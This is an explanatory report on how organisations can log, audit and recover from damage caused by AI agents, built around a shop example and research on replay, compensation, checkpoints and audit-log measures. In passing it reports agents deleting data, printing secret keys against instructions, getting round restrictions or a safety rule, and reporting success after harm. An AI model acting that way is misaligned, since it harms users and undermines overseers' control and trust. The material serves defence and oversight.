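A proxy in front of the server logs each request before the server processes it, so the log contains what users asked for even if the server handled it wrongly. If a badly configured filter had thrown away incoming messages, replaying the log would deliver them.

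The log has to identify each message in a way that still works after the repair. Email programs often refer to a message by its position in a folder, so replaying a request to delete message 5 could delete the wrong one. Brown and Patterson gave every message a permanent identifier to prevent this.

Replay can also change something a user has already seen. The system compares the new output with the original, and if a message has changed or disappeared, it puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. If the user had deleted a message after reading the old version, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.

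Rejected mail needs different treatment because the sender may act on the rejection. The system tells the sender at once that delivery failed, but typically waits four hours before making the rejection final. If the operator fixes the server within that time, the message still arrives.

In a test with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took nearly ten minutes. The storage device's own restore function took about eight seconds, but it destroyed all newer snapshots. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as requests had arrived, so half an hour of peak traffic would take about 23 minutes to replay. These tests measured speed and storage, and Brown and Patterson left it to a later study to test whether the system helps operators fix real mistakes.

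If the shop had a similar proxy, the staff could rewind to just before 14:12, when there were 5,030 orders, and replay the 120 that came later. This would give 5,150 orders, and a corrected clean-up would remove the 300 duplicates to leave 4,850. But if a customer received a false cancellation at 14:20 and placed the same order again at 14:30, the repaired table would contain both orders. Copying the 900 orders back into the live table would have the same result, so either way the staff should check for repeat orders before shipping anything.

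### Undoing only what depended on the bad action

Rewinding everything also repeats a lot of work that the damage never affected. Retro, a Linux system that Kim, Wang and colleagues presented in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), tries to repeat only the affected work. While the machine runs, Retro logs which processes read and changed which files. An administrator who discovers an intrusion names the action that started it, and Retro then does the following:

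1. It restores the files that the action changed and treats the action as if it had never happened.
2. It finds later actions that used those files.
3. It compares each action's corrected input with its original input.
4. If the two match, it keeps the action's results. Otherwise, it runs the action again with the corrected input and checks whatever depended on the results.

Retro limits how much it redoes by comparing the result of each repeated step with the original result. Suppose an intruder adds an account to a machine's password file. Every later login reads that file, so a system that reran everything that depended on it would redo all the users' work. Retro repeats only the lookup of each user's own entry, finds the entry unchanged, and leaves the user's session alone.

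Kim and colleagues tried this on a real attack in which an intruder changed the administrator's password. Retro repaired one process and four files. When they turned the comparison off, it repaired 430 processes and 274 files.

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks, and it repaired each one without undoing legitimate work. Five of the repairs needed no help from the administrator according to the detailed results, or six according to the paper's summary. The hardest case was a malicious version of the program that handles remote logins, because every later login depended on it and Retro couldn't repeat what users had done on their own computers. The administrator would have to redo each session by hand, which the researchers concede would not be practical on a real system.

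Deciding which links to follow is hard, as tests of an older system, Taser, show. Kim and colleagues compared its four settings on six of the attacks. The setting that followed every link undid legitimate work in all six. The others ignored some kinds of link, such as communication between processes or the contents of files. The setting that ignored the most missed part of the attack in four cases, and no setting handled all six correctly.

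Retro slowed a website for submitting conference papers by 35%, and heavier workloads by 89% to 127%. It covers only one machine and depends on the kernel and its logs being intact. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich describe an early prototype for several machines in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*. Retro repairs work by rerunning programs, which is risky for an agent because its model may produce different actions the second time. When an agent has used damaged data, undoing the results and assigning the task again is safer.

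The shop's staff can apply the same idea by hand. They list the programs that read the order table after 14:12, work out which would have produced different results, and run those again. The packing list needs redoing, but a page that showed one unaffected customer's order doesn't. Finding these programs requires a log of reads as well as changes, so PostgreSQL's `mod` setting would not be enough.

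### Repairing the orders in a copy

The staff want to undo 900 of the deletions and keep 300. To tell them apart, they can restore a copy of the database beside the live one, run a corrected search for duplicates on it, and have someone check the doubtful cases.

The staff should then try the repair on a copy of the live database that has no access to the mail or payment services, because adding an order may set off other programs. If the shop's software emails a confirmation for each new order, adding 900 orders to the live table would send 900 emails. On the isolated copy, those emails fail harmlessly and the staff discover the problem.

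The staff should check individual orders as well as the total. The repaired copy should have 4,850 orders, but it would also have 4,850 if the staff had restored 100 duplicates and missed 100 genuine orders. They need to check that all 900 genuine orders are back with their original contents, that the 300 duplicates are still gone, and that the 150 new orders haven't changed. The total will be higher on the live database because customers are still ordering, so the staff should compare order numbers there.

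### Compensation and its limits

The emails need a different kind of repair. Actions fall into three groups, depending on what someone can do about them afterwards:

| Kind of action | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Deleting an order whose contents the shop has saved | Put the old contents back |
| Compensable | Charging a card or booking a hotel | Take a new action that offsets the first, such as a refund or a cancellation |
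| Irreversible | Sending an email | Explain or correct it |

Many systems handle compensable actions with a saga, an idea that Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. A saga splits a long task into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, the saga cancels the hotel and then the flight.

*AtomicFaaS* (Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes three weaknesses of compensation. Other people and programs can see the original action until the compensation runs. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no compensation. Even a successful compensation restores the original state only approximately. For example, a customer who gets a refund may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime.

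An agent that chooses the compensating actions itself might forget a step or get the order wrong. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary program instead. The program logs every tool call, and if a step fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, it goes back through the log and calls the compensating tool for each action. It finds out which tool compensates for which from the tools' own descriptions or from the developer, and uses a model only if neither source has the answer. If it finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In the shop's case, a rollback would treat the 40 emails as having no side effects and skip them.

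### Holding irreversible actions back

Irreversible actions are safer when delayed until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this by putting an adapter around each tool. Atomix carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. When the agent tries to send an email, Atomix holds the message and tells the agent that the message is queued. Atomix sends it only on committing, which means accepting the whole group of actions as final.

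Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with tasks that should have stopped before an email went out. They used five causes of failure: a tool error, a timeout, out-of-date information, a veto by a final check, and the selection of an alternative plan running at the same time. They tested each method 100 times on each cause.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
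| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong category | 300 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Saga compensation allowed unwanted emails to be sent in four of the five kinds of failure. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of tasks that succeeded, so Atomix did not prevent unwanted emails by blocking legitimate ones. Two older methods also sent no unwanted emails, but each needed more code for every tool.

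Atomix has less of an advantage when the actions are reversible. In a test on simulated retail tasks where 30% of tool calls failed, it finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for restoring a checkpoint and retrying.

Atomix also depends on something detecting a failure. The shop agent's script finished normally and the agent reported success, so Atomix would have committed the task and sent all 40 emails. Atomix allows checks before the commit, but someone has to write them. To stop the emails, the shop would have needed a check such as a rule blocking any clean-up that deletes more orders than there are known duplicates.

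A group of irreversible actions can also succeed only in part. If the mail service failed permanently after sending 25 of the 40 emails, Atomix could not recall those 25. It would stop and record which emails had been sent.

### Preparing for a reversal before acting

An otherwise reversible action can't be undone if nobody saved the old data. *CoAgent*, by Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), requires each tool that changes something to have three parts: one that saves whatever a reversal would need, one that makes the change, and a script that undoes it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves a copy of its structure and rows. CoAgent marks tools that send external mail or make payments as unrecoverable, and does not run them until every agent ahead of the calling agent in a fixed order has committed its work.

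Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent to let several agents work on the same systems at once, and it deletes the saved data when an agent's session commits. If the shop agent's session had committed at the end of its run, CoAgent would have deleted the copy of the 1,200 orders at 14:40, 20 minutes before the staff noticed the loss. A shop that wants to use this method for recovery has to keep the saved data longer and store it where the agent can't delete it.

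AtomicFaaS has a related rule for small programs that a cloud platform runs on demand. Before a program calls an outside service, AtomicFaaS records the call in a log kept outside the program. It adds the reply to the log when it arrives, because a cancellation may need a booking number from it. Since the record comes first, every action has a record even after a crash, though some records may describe calls that never happened. If the program fails, another process reads the log and cancels the completed actions in reverse order. AtomicFaaS holds back emails until the program has succeeded.

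Heisterberg and colleagues tested AtomicFaaS on a travel booking program by making one service at a time refuse a call, or by shutting the program down during a call. An ordinary saga built into the program could not recall an email it had sent, and its code for undoing completed steps stopped when the program shut down. AtomicFaaS left no bookings, payments or emails behind in any test, and added about one millisecond per call. But the services were simulated, and the prototype covers only calls that programs make in one standard way. The prototype also can't tell whether a call succeeded if the program crashes before the reply arrives.

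### When nobody knows whether an action happened

A request may have no result because of a crash or because no reply arrived before the timeout. The service may or may not have carried out the request, and after a timeout it may still be working on it. The agent, the harness and the proxy can't tell which is true. Repeating the request could send a second email or payment, but not repeating it could leave the job undone.

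Asking the service whether the action has happened doesn't always help. Zhu and colleagues explain that a service can correctly report that no payment exists while the original request is still waiting in its queue. If the agent then tries again, both payments may go through. A search may also miss a payment the service has just completed.

Only the receiving service can settle the question, because only it knows what it did with the request. It can help in several ways:

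- It can recognise a repeated request by an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to the original and to every retry. The service then carries out the action only once. This works only while the service remembers the key.
- It can guarantee that any request it accepted will succeed or fail within a set time.
- It can give a final answer about a particular request, as opposed to confirming that the request arrived.

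Better local records can't replace these guarantees. Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message, or created or changed a resource. They caused a failure between the action and the checkpoint meant to record it. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first, for instance by paying twice, and in 93 when the checkpoint came first, because the system could skip an action that had never happened.

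A compensating action can also time out. If a refund request gets no reply, the staff again don't know whether the request went through.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether advice from a planning program would help models in these situations. The models had to finish interrupted tasks in simulations, and a safety check blocked any action that might cause new harm. With the advice, they reached a result that the evidence could confirm as complete and safe in 30 of 58 trials, compared with 9 with the same evidence but no advice. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler methods each reached a confirmed result in 28 of 37 tasks, so the study doesn't show that planning is better than good fixed rules. The planner also had a list of everything each service might do, which real operators rarely have.

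### Correcting the 40 emails

Staff can find the recipients and the time of each message in the mail service's log. Suppose 28 of the emails were about cancelled genuine orders and 12 were about cancelled duplicates. The 28 customers need to hear that their orders are going ahead. The other 12 messages were accurate, but those customers may think nothing is coming, so a short clarification would help them too. Most of the other customers who lost orders received no email and probably don't know that anything happened.

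The staff should restore and verify the orders before they send the corrections, or they might promise an order that is still missing. But they shouldn't wait long, since customers may already be buying elsewhere. They should also ask anyone who placed the same order again which of the two to keep.

Now suppose the harness's log shows 39 confirmations and one timeout. If the mail service's log lists all 40 messages, the last one went out and its recipient needs a correction. If it lists only 39, the staff have to find out whether the last request could still be in the queue. If they can't find out from the service, they can write the recipient a message that makes sense either way: "You may receive a cancellation notice for your order. Please ignore it, as your order is going ahead."

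Sending a correction can time out too. If the mail service supports idempotency keys, the staff should give each correction its own key and reuse that key for any retry. Otherwise, they should check the service's log before resending a correction.

### Why a correct restore can still be unsafe

A restore can put back exactly the right data and still cause harm when the agent resumes. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes malicious code from a project, scans the cleaned files and notes that they passed. Someone then restores the files to their state before the clean-up, but the agent's conversation still includes the passing result. The scan was genuine but never covered the restored files, so the agent may now release the malicious code as safe.

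The cause is a recovery boundary that includes only some of the relevant state. Wu and colleagues identify five ways a restore can go wrong. To measure how often each occurs, they ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five systems, restored a random checkpoint from each run, and checked for each problem.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs, such as its files | 67.2% |
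| Inconsistent checkpoint | The checkpoint combines parts from different moments | 28.2% |
| External mismatch | The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | 11.4% |
| Different result on replay | The agent or a tool does something different the second time | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded external effect | An action outside the system remains, but the restored agent has no record of it | 2.3% |

A run can have several of these failures, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

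LangGraph and CrewAI leave files out of their checkpoints, which were incomplete in 86% and 95% of runs, respectively. Hermes and Cline can restore files and the conversation to different moments, which produced inconsistent states in about 70% of runs. E2B saves the whole sandbox and had neither problem, but half of its runs produced a different result when replayed.

These figures count mismatches that could have changed the outcome of a task, so they don't show how often a restore causes damage. The rate for external effects is probably higher for agents that send messages or make payments, since few benchmark tasks involved either. Someone recovering from an accident would also choose a checkpoint carefully rather than at random.

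After any restore, the staff should discard every check, approval and count based on the state it replaced, and repeat those that still matter. If they restored the shop's orders but resumed the agent's old conversation, the agent might rely on its earlier finding that the table was clean.

### Deciding where to resume

The newest saved state isn't always the right place to resume. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent that saves an approved version of a document and later saves an edit that fails a required check. If a tool then crashes, a system that always restores the latest version will bring back the rejected edit. If the agent later fixes the document, the final result looks fine and nobody learns that it restarted from the wrong version. Zhang and Liu reproduced this in small tests with files. They supplied the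 rules for which versions were acceptable, so the tests don't show how a system could determine that itself.

Zhang and Liu also argue that a system has to decide what the agent may do next. Even when a saved state is sound, it can be a bad place to retry a payment whose outcome is unknown. Sometimes the right decision is to stop and ask a person.

Starting a new session is safer for the shop than continuing the old one. The agent should get a new credential with narrower permissions, perhaps one that can mark orders as duplicates but not delete them. It also needs a short written description of the current state, with exact times and numbers. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions whose meaning can change after a restore, such as "now" and "current state", in their systems' runs. A note that the shop restored 900 orders at 16:10 on December 1 and sent 40 corrections will still be accurate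 if someone has to restore the agent again. The note should also list any action whose outcome is still unknown, and the agent should not repeat it until the service that received the request has confirmed whether it succeeded.

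## What the methods cost and what they leave out

The shop can't afford to record everything, and no recording method captures everything. It needs a way to judge how complete a log is before it decides what to pay for.

### Measuring how complete a log is

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that start from the relevant actions in a run, which include tool calls, database queries, outgoing requests, approvals and tasks handed to another agent.

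| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Action coverage | Share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all |
| Record fidelity | For the actions that appear, the average share of the needed fields that the log keeps |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases, such as retries, fallbacks and approvals, that the log shows |
| Policy decidability | Share of the operator's rules that someone can check from the log |
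| Attribution completeness | Share of relevant actions that the log traces back through every tool and agent to whoever started them |
| Integrity level | 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only, 2 for a hash chain, 3 for digital signatures |

Action coverage means little without record fidelity. A log that records every database call but omits the queries has full action coverage, yet nobody could use it to work out what changed. Lifecycle coverage matters because a record of only the final action leaves out how the agent reached it. Suppose a safety rule blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, a reader can't tell whether the agent complied with the rule from the start or found a way around it. Nian and colleagues count missing steps separately, because a log that shows nine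 phases out of ten could be missing one step or a thousand.

A log can get a high score and still have a serious gap. Suppose the shop has a rule that someone other than the person who started a run must approve any deletion of orders. The run has 43 relevant actions: a search for duplicates, an approval at 14:11, the clean-up script and 40 emails. The log has an entry for each action, and each entry should have five fields. Only one of the 215 fields is missing, but it is the name of the person who gave the approval, so the log doesn't show whether the run followed the rule.

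- Action coverage: 43 ÷ 43 = 100%
- Record fidelity: (42 × 1 + 4/5) ÷ 43 = 99.5%

The shop has two other rules, that the agent must use its own credential and that it may send at most 50 emails in a run. An investigator can check both from the log but can't tell whether an employee approved their own run, so policy decidability is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no entry contains, nobody can tell whether anyone followed the rule or broke it, however many events the log holds. It therefore makes sense to write down the questions an investigator would ask before choosing the fields. Repair has the same problem when a log records how many orders were deleted but not which ones.

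Action coverage is a share of all the actions that happened. The log under test can't supply that total, so the shop would need a second source for it. Nian and colleagues don't say how high each score should be, and they have not yet measured all the scores on one working system.

### What checking and signing each call costs in time

Nian and colleagues take their timings from Aegis, a program that members of the same team built. Aegis checks each tool call against the operator's rules before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also adds a signed entry to a hash chain. Over 1,000 calls, this took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and one call in a hundred took more than 23.1 milliseconds. The Flight Recorder takes only 48 microseconds. Aegis is probably slower because it sends every call to a separate checking service and waits for the answer. The delay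 is still short compared with the time a model takes to reply. An agent making 100,000 tool calls a month would spend about 14 minutes a month waiting for Aegis.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set but flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent making 100,000 harmless calls a month would trigger 1,200 false alarms. The researchers selected the calls in both sets, so the false alarm rate in real work could be much higher or lower.

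The same work reports 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, as a sign that such projects aren't ready for audits. These findings are weak evidence about logs, since most of them are about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. A later version of the same scanner produced 680 findings on another platform, OpenClaw, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false positives.

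### Attributing text when the logs are missing

Sometimes no log survives, for instance because someone pasted the agents' output into a report and discarded the rest. Nian and colleagues describe a method for identifying which agent wrote each part of a text. While each agent generates text, the system slightly shifts its choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor who has the keys can later look for these patterns. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent.

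When the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, attribution scores fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. These scores look no better than picking at random among four to six agents, which would be right 17% to 25% of the time, though the comparison may be unfair. The other methods in the test scored only 0% to 4.2%, so the measure is probably stricter than a simple count of right answers. Either way, the scores are too low to settle which agent was responsible.

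The method also has to be in place before the run, like a log. Nobody has tested it against someone who tries to remove the patterns. It identifies who wrote a passage but doesn't show what an agent did. For the shop, it might show which agent wrote the cancellation emails, but it couldn't identify any of the deleted orders.

### What each method can and can't do

| Method | What it establishes | Main blind spot | Can it restore state? | What the shop has to trust |
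|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness's log | What the harness says the agent did | Anything the harness dropped or changed | No | The harness |
| Outside ledger | What passed between harness and model, and which processes ran | Changes inside remote services | No | The operator and the kernel |
| Database statement log | Which credential sent which command, and when | Everything outside the database | No | The database's administrators |
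| Tamper-evident log | That nobody has changed an entry since the last anchor | Entries that were false or missing from the start | No | Whoever holds the outside fingerprint |
| Event sourcing | Every change that went through the event store, in order | Changes that bypass the store | Yes | The programs that write the events |
| Independent snapshots | What the data contained at certain times | Changes between snapshots, and who made them | Yes, to the time of a snapshot | The backup machine and its credential |
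| Point-in-time recovery | What the database contained at any moment in the window | Who made a change, and data stored elsewhere | Yes, to any moment in the window | An unbroken archive |
| Holding back or compensating for actions | Which outside actions are waiting, done or offset | Failures that nothing detects | Partly | The adapter around each tool |

Repairing the damage and finding out who caused it takes two kinds of method, because snapshots and point-in-time recovery only restore data, and the methods that identify who did something can't restore any. In the shop's case, a statement log and point-in-time recovery together cover nearly everything the staff needed except the emails.

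Adding methods helps only if they fail for different reasons, so a database log is a better addition to the harness's log than a hash chain over the same entries.

### A yearly budget for one agent

Suppose the shop's agent makes 100,000 tool calls a month. The budget below assumes the following:

- Each call adds a log entry of 1 KB, and the shop keeps entries for a year.
- The full payload of a call (everything sent to the model and the tools, and everything they returned) averages 200 KB. The shop also keeps payloads for a year.
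- The database takes up 50 GB. The shop makes one full copy a day and keeps each for 30 days.
- The database server archives a 16 MB log segment every minute, without compression, and the shop keeps the segments for 30 days.
- An employee's time costs $75 an hour.

Amazon's list price for standard storage in Virginia was $0.023 per gigabyte per month in September 2026. The budget prices writes at $0.005 per 1,000, the rate in a worked example on AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page. It leaves out the writes for the daily copies, which would cost very little. The table shows a year in which every store has already reached its full size.

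| Item | Amount | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries | 1.2 GB | $6.33 |
| Full payloads | 240 GB | $72.24 |
| Daily database copies | 1,500 GB | $414.00 |
| Database log archive | 691 GB | $193.40 |
| All storage | | $685.97 |
| Restore drills | Four a year, four hours each | $1,200.00 |
| Reading logs | One hour a week | $3,900.00 |
| Total | | $5,785.97 |

The daily copies make up 60% of the storage bill. Together with the log archive, they cost $607, and a shop would want both even without an agent. Customers of a managed database usually pay for some of this through the service's fee. The storage added only because of the agent costs about $79 a year.

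That figure depends heavily on the size of the payloads. Each request to a model normally repeats the whole conversation so far, and the average payload of 200 KB is roughly 50,000 tokens. If the average were ten times larger, the payloads would cost $668 a year, more than the daily copies. The shop could avoid most of that cost by storing only what each request adds to the previous one.

Choosing a storage class with a lower price per gigabyte can raise the bill. AWS charges for at least 128 KB per file in its infrequent-access class, so a 1 KB log entry would cost as much as a 128 KB one. Storing a year of entries this way, one per file, would cost about $23 instead of 33 cents, before the charge for writing them. The cheapest AWS archive classes add 40 KB of billable data to each file and charge for at least 90 or 180 days of storage. Bundling entries into large files solves the problem,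 but an entry waiting to be bundled isn't yet safe. The shop can send each entry to a separate log server immediately and bundle the entries from there.

Staff time costs more than seven times as much as storage, and it's the item a busy shop is most likely to cut. An hour a week isn't nearly enough to read roughly 23,000 new entries. A program would first need to pick out deletions, outgoing messages and discrepancies between logs, and the employee would have to look only at those. The budget leaves out the costs of setup, the log server and the machine staff use to practise restores.

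### Personal data and secrets in the logs

A complete log of the shop agent's work would hold customers' names and addresses, the text of 40 emails and any password the agent read. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report from the security company Cyera, argue that an agent's prompts, plans and outputs need the same protection as the records it works on. In one of their cases, Claude Code printed secret keys in the terminal despite explicit instructions not to. A harness that saved this output would have saved the keys too. If a log leaked, the shop could replace any keys in it but not its customers' home addresses.

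Logs can also conflict with the law. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. Append-only logs and hash chains are designed to prevent or expose deletions, so they make it hard to erase one person's data.

A common answer is to encrypt the entries and destroy the key when the data has to go:

1. The recorder creates a separate key for each customer and encrypts that customer's details before writing an entry.
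2. The hash chain covers the encrypted text.
3. The shop stores the keys outside the log, in a place that allows deletion.
4. When a customer asks for erasure, the shop destroys that customer's key and every copy of it.

The encrypted text doesn't change, so the chain still passes its checks, but nobody can read that customer's details. The keys become a new weak point for recovery, because an agent that deleted them all would make the whole log unreadable without changing any entry. They therefore need to be kept as separate from the agent as the backups are, even though someone at the shop must be able to delete them.

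Data protection authorities accept this method only in part. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the EU's authorities together, adopted its final guidelines on blockchains in July 2026. According to the EDPB (2026), destroying the key makes the data unintelligible only until someone breaks the encryption, and doesn't work if the key has already leaked. It adds that encrypted personal data is still personal data. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, had asked the board to confirm that destroying a key fulfils the right to erasure. The board didn't confirm this in the final guidelines, and it advises against putting personal data on a blockchain in plain, encrypted or hashed form.

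The EDPB wrote these guidelines for blockchains, where many parties may hold copies and none can delete them all. They apply to a company's own log only by analogy, since the company can delete a whole year of entries. But the EDPB's preferred design would suit a company too. The shop would keep the personal details in an ordinary database and put only a fingerprint of them in the log, made with a secret key or a long random value. If it later erased the details and the key or random value, the log would still pass its checks, but an investigator would learn only that an entry had existed. The fingerprint also counts as personal data, so this design reduces the legal problem without removing it.

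Backups raise the same issue, and the rules are less settled. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questions. Deleting data from backups was one of seven recurring problems. The board says it may issue guidance on how quickly organisations must do this. For now, national authorities differ. According to ComplyDog, a privacy software vendor, the British regulator accepts that data may stay in a backup until the normal schedule overwrites it, as long as nobody uses it for anything else. According to the backup company ProBackup, the Danish authority requires deletion from backups if it is technically possible.

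If the shop keeps each backup for 30 days, an erased customer's details would normally be gone from the backups within a month. Restoring a backup before then could bring them back. The shop therefore needs a list of completed erasures, by customer number, so that staff can repeat them on any restored copy before it goes live. The list has to be stored outside the database, or a restore would remove its latest entries too.

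The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for legal claims. If a customer sued over a cancelled order, the shop might be able to keep the log entries about it. The exception wouldn't justify keeping every payload forever in case of a dispute. A reasonable compromise is to delete payloads after a month or two and keep the small log entries for longer, with order numbers instead of names. The shop would then lose some detail about any damage it noticed late. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs conflict with privacy, but they have not established which privacy methods would leave enough detail for an audit.

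### Whether prevention is the better investment

All this money goes towards recovering from damage. It might do more good if the shop spent it on preventing damage, through narrow permissions and human approvals. The PocketOS deletion supports this view, since a token that could only manage web domains would have saved the database at almost no cost.

Agents also cause losses through actions they are allowed to take. The shop's agent had permission to delete duplicate orders, and it used a script from the shop's own code. An employee asked to approve "remove duplicate orders" would probably have said yes. A request that gave the number of orders, 1,200, might have stopped the deletion, but someone would first have had to build a step to count them.

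Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 188 incidents in which an agent harmed an organisation with no attacker involved. They list 65 cases of deleted data or code, and 59 of weak access controls or agents getting round restrictions. They say most of the deletions came from coding agents working without any confirmation step, which is an argument for prevention. But they don't report how many of the harmful actions were within the agent's permissions, so their counts don't settle the dispute.

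The sample has other weaknesses. Cyera sells security products for AI agents. A language model did the first sorting, followed by a manual review. The category counts add up to 218 instead of 188, and the report doesn't explain why. The report, dated May 28, also says that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Crane had posted a month earlier that the data was recovered. The report is good evidence that such deletions happen, but it doesn't reliably show how often.

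Prevention has running costs too. If each of the 1,200 monthly false alarms from a checker like Aegis took an employee one minute, handling them would use 240 hours a year and cost $18,000 at the same wage, three times the whole recovery budget. Narrower permissions also limit what an agent can do. L3M's agents solved about a third fewer tasks without a shell.

A calculation with invented figures shows when each kind of spending pays off. Suppose that permanently losing the 900 orders would cost the shop $45,000 and that, without precautions, such an accident would happen once every two years.

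- Expected loss without precautions: $45,000 ÷ 2 = $22,500 a year
- Expected loss if narrow permissions reduce accidents to one in ten years: $45,000 ÷ 10 = $4,500 a year

Once the permissions are narrowed, recovery can save at most $4,500 a year on average, which is less than the $5,786 it costs, so the critics are right on these numbers. But if the accident destroyed the whole database and cost $450,000, the expected loss would be $45,000 a year even with the narrower permissions, and recovery would save several times what it costs. An average also understates the danger to a small business, which might not survive one loss of that size.

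Spending on checks and spending on logs overlap, because a program like Aegis both checks and logs each call. Nian and colleagues point out that people will still need a record of the actions the checker allowed and of any time a person overruled it. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, whom ITPro quotes on the PocketOS case, also asks for both minimal permissions and a real-time audit trail for each agent.

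A shop with little money should start by giving the agent a separate, narrow credential, which costs almost nothing and also makes the database's log easier to read. It should then keep database copies out of the agent's reach and regularly practice restoring them, which costs about $1,800 a year including the log archive. It can add full payload logs later, since they are the hardest to protect and the staff could have repaired the order table without them.

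## What deployed agent platforms keep

A small shop is unlikely to build its own ledger or recovery tools. Until something goes wrong, it will probably rely on whatever its agent product saves, which may include a log of the agent's actions and checkpoints of its work.

### Logs in sixteen open-source frameworks

Dai and colleagues audited the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

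| Rating | What the framework keeps | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Present | An append-only log that an outsider can check against something the framework did not write | None |
| Partial | An append-only audit log that the framework writes itself | Cline, moatless-tools, deepseek-harness |
| Absent | No audit log, only a session file for resuming work, or a log that the framework rewrites in normal use | The other 13, including aider, Codex, Gemini CLI, opencode and SWE-agent |

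Even OpenHands, which saves every event as a separate file, is among the thirteen.

The researchers used one fixed version of each framework, and ten of those versions dated from August 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 read each framework's code three times without being told what result to expect, and the majority verdict became the rating. The model had to quote the code behind each verdict with its file and line number, and a program confirmed that the files existed.

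It's harder to show that something is absent, because the relevant code may be in a file the model never opened. Claude Opus therefore reviewed every "absent" rating and named files that might have been missed, and Claude Sonnet 5 made three fresh readings after being pointed to those files. This raised one framework's audit-record rating from absent to partial, and no absent rating changed to present.

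DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the audit and also found no framework with a checkable record. Its ratings matched 15 of the 16 original ones. The exception was aider, which it rated as partial, but a blind human review supported the original rating.

The audit had also rated nine other properties, such as whether automated tests run the framework's main loop. In a wider human check, two people redid 33 of these ratings without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 26 (78.8%), one fewer than needed to meet the 80% target the researchers had set in advance, so the researchers make no claims about those properties. None of the 33 ratings concerned the audit record, so this check provides little evidence about the main finding, which rests on the two models and the code they quoted.

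The finding that no framework has a checkable record is firmer than the split between three and thirteen. In a follow-up, the researchers rated the session record, the file that describes the run, instead of any separate audit log. No framework reached the level that requires a second writer outside the framework, and Cline and moatless-tools dropped to the lowest level because they rewrite or delete session records in normal use. Someone investigating a Cline run should therefore save its audit log, `hooks.jsonl`, as well as the session record.

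Four of the sixteen projects had five or fewer code changes in the past year, so the term "deployed" applies only loosely to some of them. Without those four, the result is still none out of twelve. The audit leaves out closed products such as Claude Code because the researchers needed public source code they could pin to one version. Closed products may keep better or worse records.

The audit covered only what is in each framework's repository. An organisation may run the same framework behind a logging proxy, or connect it to a database that keeps its own statement log. The result applies to the framework as installed, which may well be all a small organisation has.

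This matters more in practice for some frameworks than for others. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with their outside ledger and found 33, about 9%, that would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. Misleading records were rare in the other frameworks tested, but a user could not have ruled out the problem from the record alone.

Code size and storage don't seem to be the main obstacles to an outside ledger. The researchers' version took about 230 lines of code, not counting the rules for each record format. In their runs with GPT-5.5, the ledger had to hold only slightly more data than the records it checked, though their storage method used 2.78 times as much. Some related software has begun to add protection. Dapr, a toolkit for distributed applications, added tamper detection for its workflow histories in June 2026, but users have to turn it on.

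### Checkpoints and shell commands

Checkpoints are much more common than checkable logs. Coding products differ most in how they handle changes made through the shell, which agents use to run scripts and often use when deleting files in bulk.

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt. Each checkpoint covers only files that the agent changes with its editing tools, and Anthropic warns that rewinding doesn't undo changes made by shell commands. Rewinding usually doesn't undo changes made by subagents either. If Claude Code used the shell to delete the 48,000 project files in the September 2026 incident, its checkpoints could not have restored them.

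Cline's checkpoints also cover changes that shell commands make within the project. Cline's *Checkpoints* recommends combining them with automatic approval of the agent's actions because "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". That is fair for a bad edit to a project file, but not for a command that deletes orders from a remote database or sends 40 emails. Automatic approval also removes a chance to stop such a command.

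According to GitHub, its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, takes a snapshot of the workspace at each prompt. Restoring a snapshot undoes the effects of shell commands on the workspace, but it also undoes the user's own edits and deletes any files created since the snapshot. The shop would have the same problem if it restored its whole database and lost the 150 new orders.

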